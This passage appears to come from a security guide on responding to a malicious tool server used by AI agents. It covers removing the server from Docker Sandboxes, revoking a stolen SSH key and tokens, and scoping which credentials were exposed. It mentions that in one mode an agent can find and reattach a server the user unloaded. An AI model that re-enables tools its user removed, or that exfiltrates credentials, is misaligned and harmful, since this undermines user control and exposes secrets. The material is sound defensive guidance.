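If the test had shown the SSH key leaving the machine, the reviewer would have removed the tool at once. Removal can take several steps. In Docker Sandboxes, a user can unload a server from a running sandbox, but in one mode the agent can find the server and attach it again. Deleting the server's registration prevents this, but the user has to separately delete any API keys stored on the machine for its request headers.

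The user has to revoke a stolen key at the service that issued it and create a new one, because deleting the key from the machine does not stop a thief from using it. The same applies to access tokens from logins, which may keep working after the user removes the tool. The new credentials should go only onto a clean machine, because malware that is still running could steal them too.

The reviewer should base the list of credentials on what the tool could read as well as what the log shows it sent. A local server often has the user's own permissions, so the list may include keys in files and environment variables unrelated to the tool. The reviewer should also check when the harmful version arrived. If it ran for a week before the allowlist was in place, the refused connection in the log may not have been its first attempt.
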